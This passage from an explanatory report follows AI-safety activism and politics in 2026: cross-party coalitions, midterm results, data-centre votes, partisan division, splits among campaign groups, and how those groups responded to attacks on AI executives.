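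The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a coalition across political lines. In January 2026 about 90 activists, union representatives, religious leaders and conservative commentators met in a New Orleans hotel, many without knowing who else would be there. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that the institute deliberately left out the AI industry. The meeting led to a Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters included the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon both called for laws to slow AI down.

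The November elections gave this approach some support. ynet attributes pro-regulation candidates' success to presenting an abstract fear of extinction in terms of everyday problems such as jobs, children's safety and, above all, data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 elections. Public First, a network that Anthropic helps to fund, backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier AI.

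Leading the Future had a better record, with 41 of its 48 candidates winning, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. It also helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's law, in a primary where Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Neither group's record shows what voters thought about catastrophic risk.

The votes against data centres are also less relevant to catastrophe than they may seem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* points out that even if developers couldn't build elsewhere, better algorithms could make AI more capable without new data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Cato opposes a national ban, but it is reasonable to conclude from these details that dozens of local votes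 shouldn't be treated as a verdict on AI.

Leicht's fear that other causes would take over has partly come true. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres that would last until Congress made AI safe, shared out its profits and stopped it from raising electricity bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind the proposal. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez called problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs "existential".

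But the takeover was incomplete, because six months later Sanders and Casar introduced a separate bill aimed directly at superintelligence. The coalition had included the demand, but it is less clear whether unions and opponents of data centres would give up something they wanted in order to pass the bill.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told Hindustan Times that supporters of a federal law might need to compromise with Republicans on whether it should cover only existential risks or also lawsuits and children's use of chatbots. The last two subjects are much of what attracts people to a wider coalition. An advocate could recruit parents by promising to protect their children from chatbots, then find that Republicans would support the bill only if that protection were removed.

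The Republican organisers Brendan and Randan Steinhauser are recruiting conservatives, parents and faith leaders, and see protests over data centres as a step towards rules on superintelligence. Their interviewer in Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* doubts that this will lead to action quickly enough. His doubt is reasonable if superintelligence is a year or two away, but a narrow campaign would also need enough votes by then and would start with fewer allies.

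### Partisan division

Republicans and Democrats were already dividing over AI risk by September 2026, as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had feared. Trump called AI's supposed danger to humanity a "hoax" and supporters of a slowdown "treasonists". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought AI companies should police themselves. The Democratic leaders in both chambers wanted urgent action, and Carson predicted that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support some kind of pause.

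Mass campaigns don't seem to have caused this split. Trump's outburst came just after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Amodei calling for companies to slow down. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile article from the right, also focuses on Amodei, Altman and Coxon. It accuses them of trying to create a cartel that would shut out smaller companies, an accusation that would be much harder to make against protesters with no stake in the industry.

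The partisan division is also incomplete. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Trump signed his voluntary accord with the companies two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. But deliberately inviting Bannon and Sanders to the same stage hasn't stopped the parties' leaders from moving apart. Advocates still need Republican votes to override a veto.

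Campaigners have also split, as Leicht predicted. PauseAI says that Stop AI's founders set up their own group because PauseAI wouldn't let them protest illegally. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore accuses Yudkowsky of damaging the cause's reputation with the people her group needs to reach. Such quarrels take up campaigners' time, though a group may also protect itself by keeping its distance from an unpopular figure.

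### Violence and the groups' response

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters, and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. Transformer reports that he had written online about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

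Chris Lehane, a senior executive at OpenAI, was among those who blamed the attack on the incendiary language of "doomers". The suspect's reading could plausibly have influenced him, but anyone could join the chat server, and many people have read the same arguments without attacking anybody. One case is not enough to establish whether campaigns about extinction make violence more likely, and it doesn't make other campaigners guilty of violence. Police arrested two other people for shooting at the same house within 48 hours, and they reportedly had no connection to the suspect.

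Transformer suggests that a broad movement might even prevent attacks by giving angry people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate activism, much of it about threats to human survival, did not lead to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging, but climate activists rarely claim that a few named people may kill everyone within a few years.

Organisations can at least control what their own representatives say. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, its director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. It had hired him a little over two weeks earlier. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut.

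A group can also notice a dangerous member before the police do. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI is the most radical of the main protest groups, and its members were close enough to the man to see what he was doing. PauseAI had much less chance of noticing a threat from someone who posted on its server about once every three weeks.
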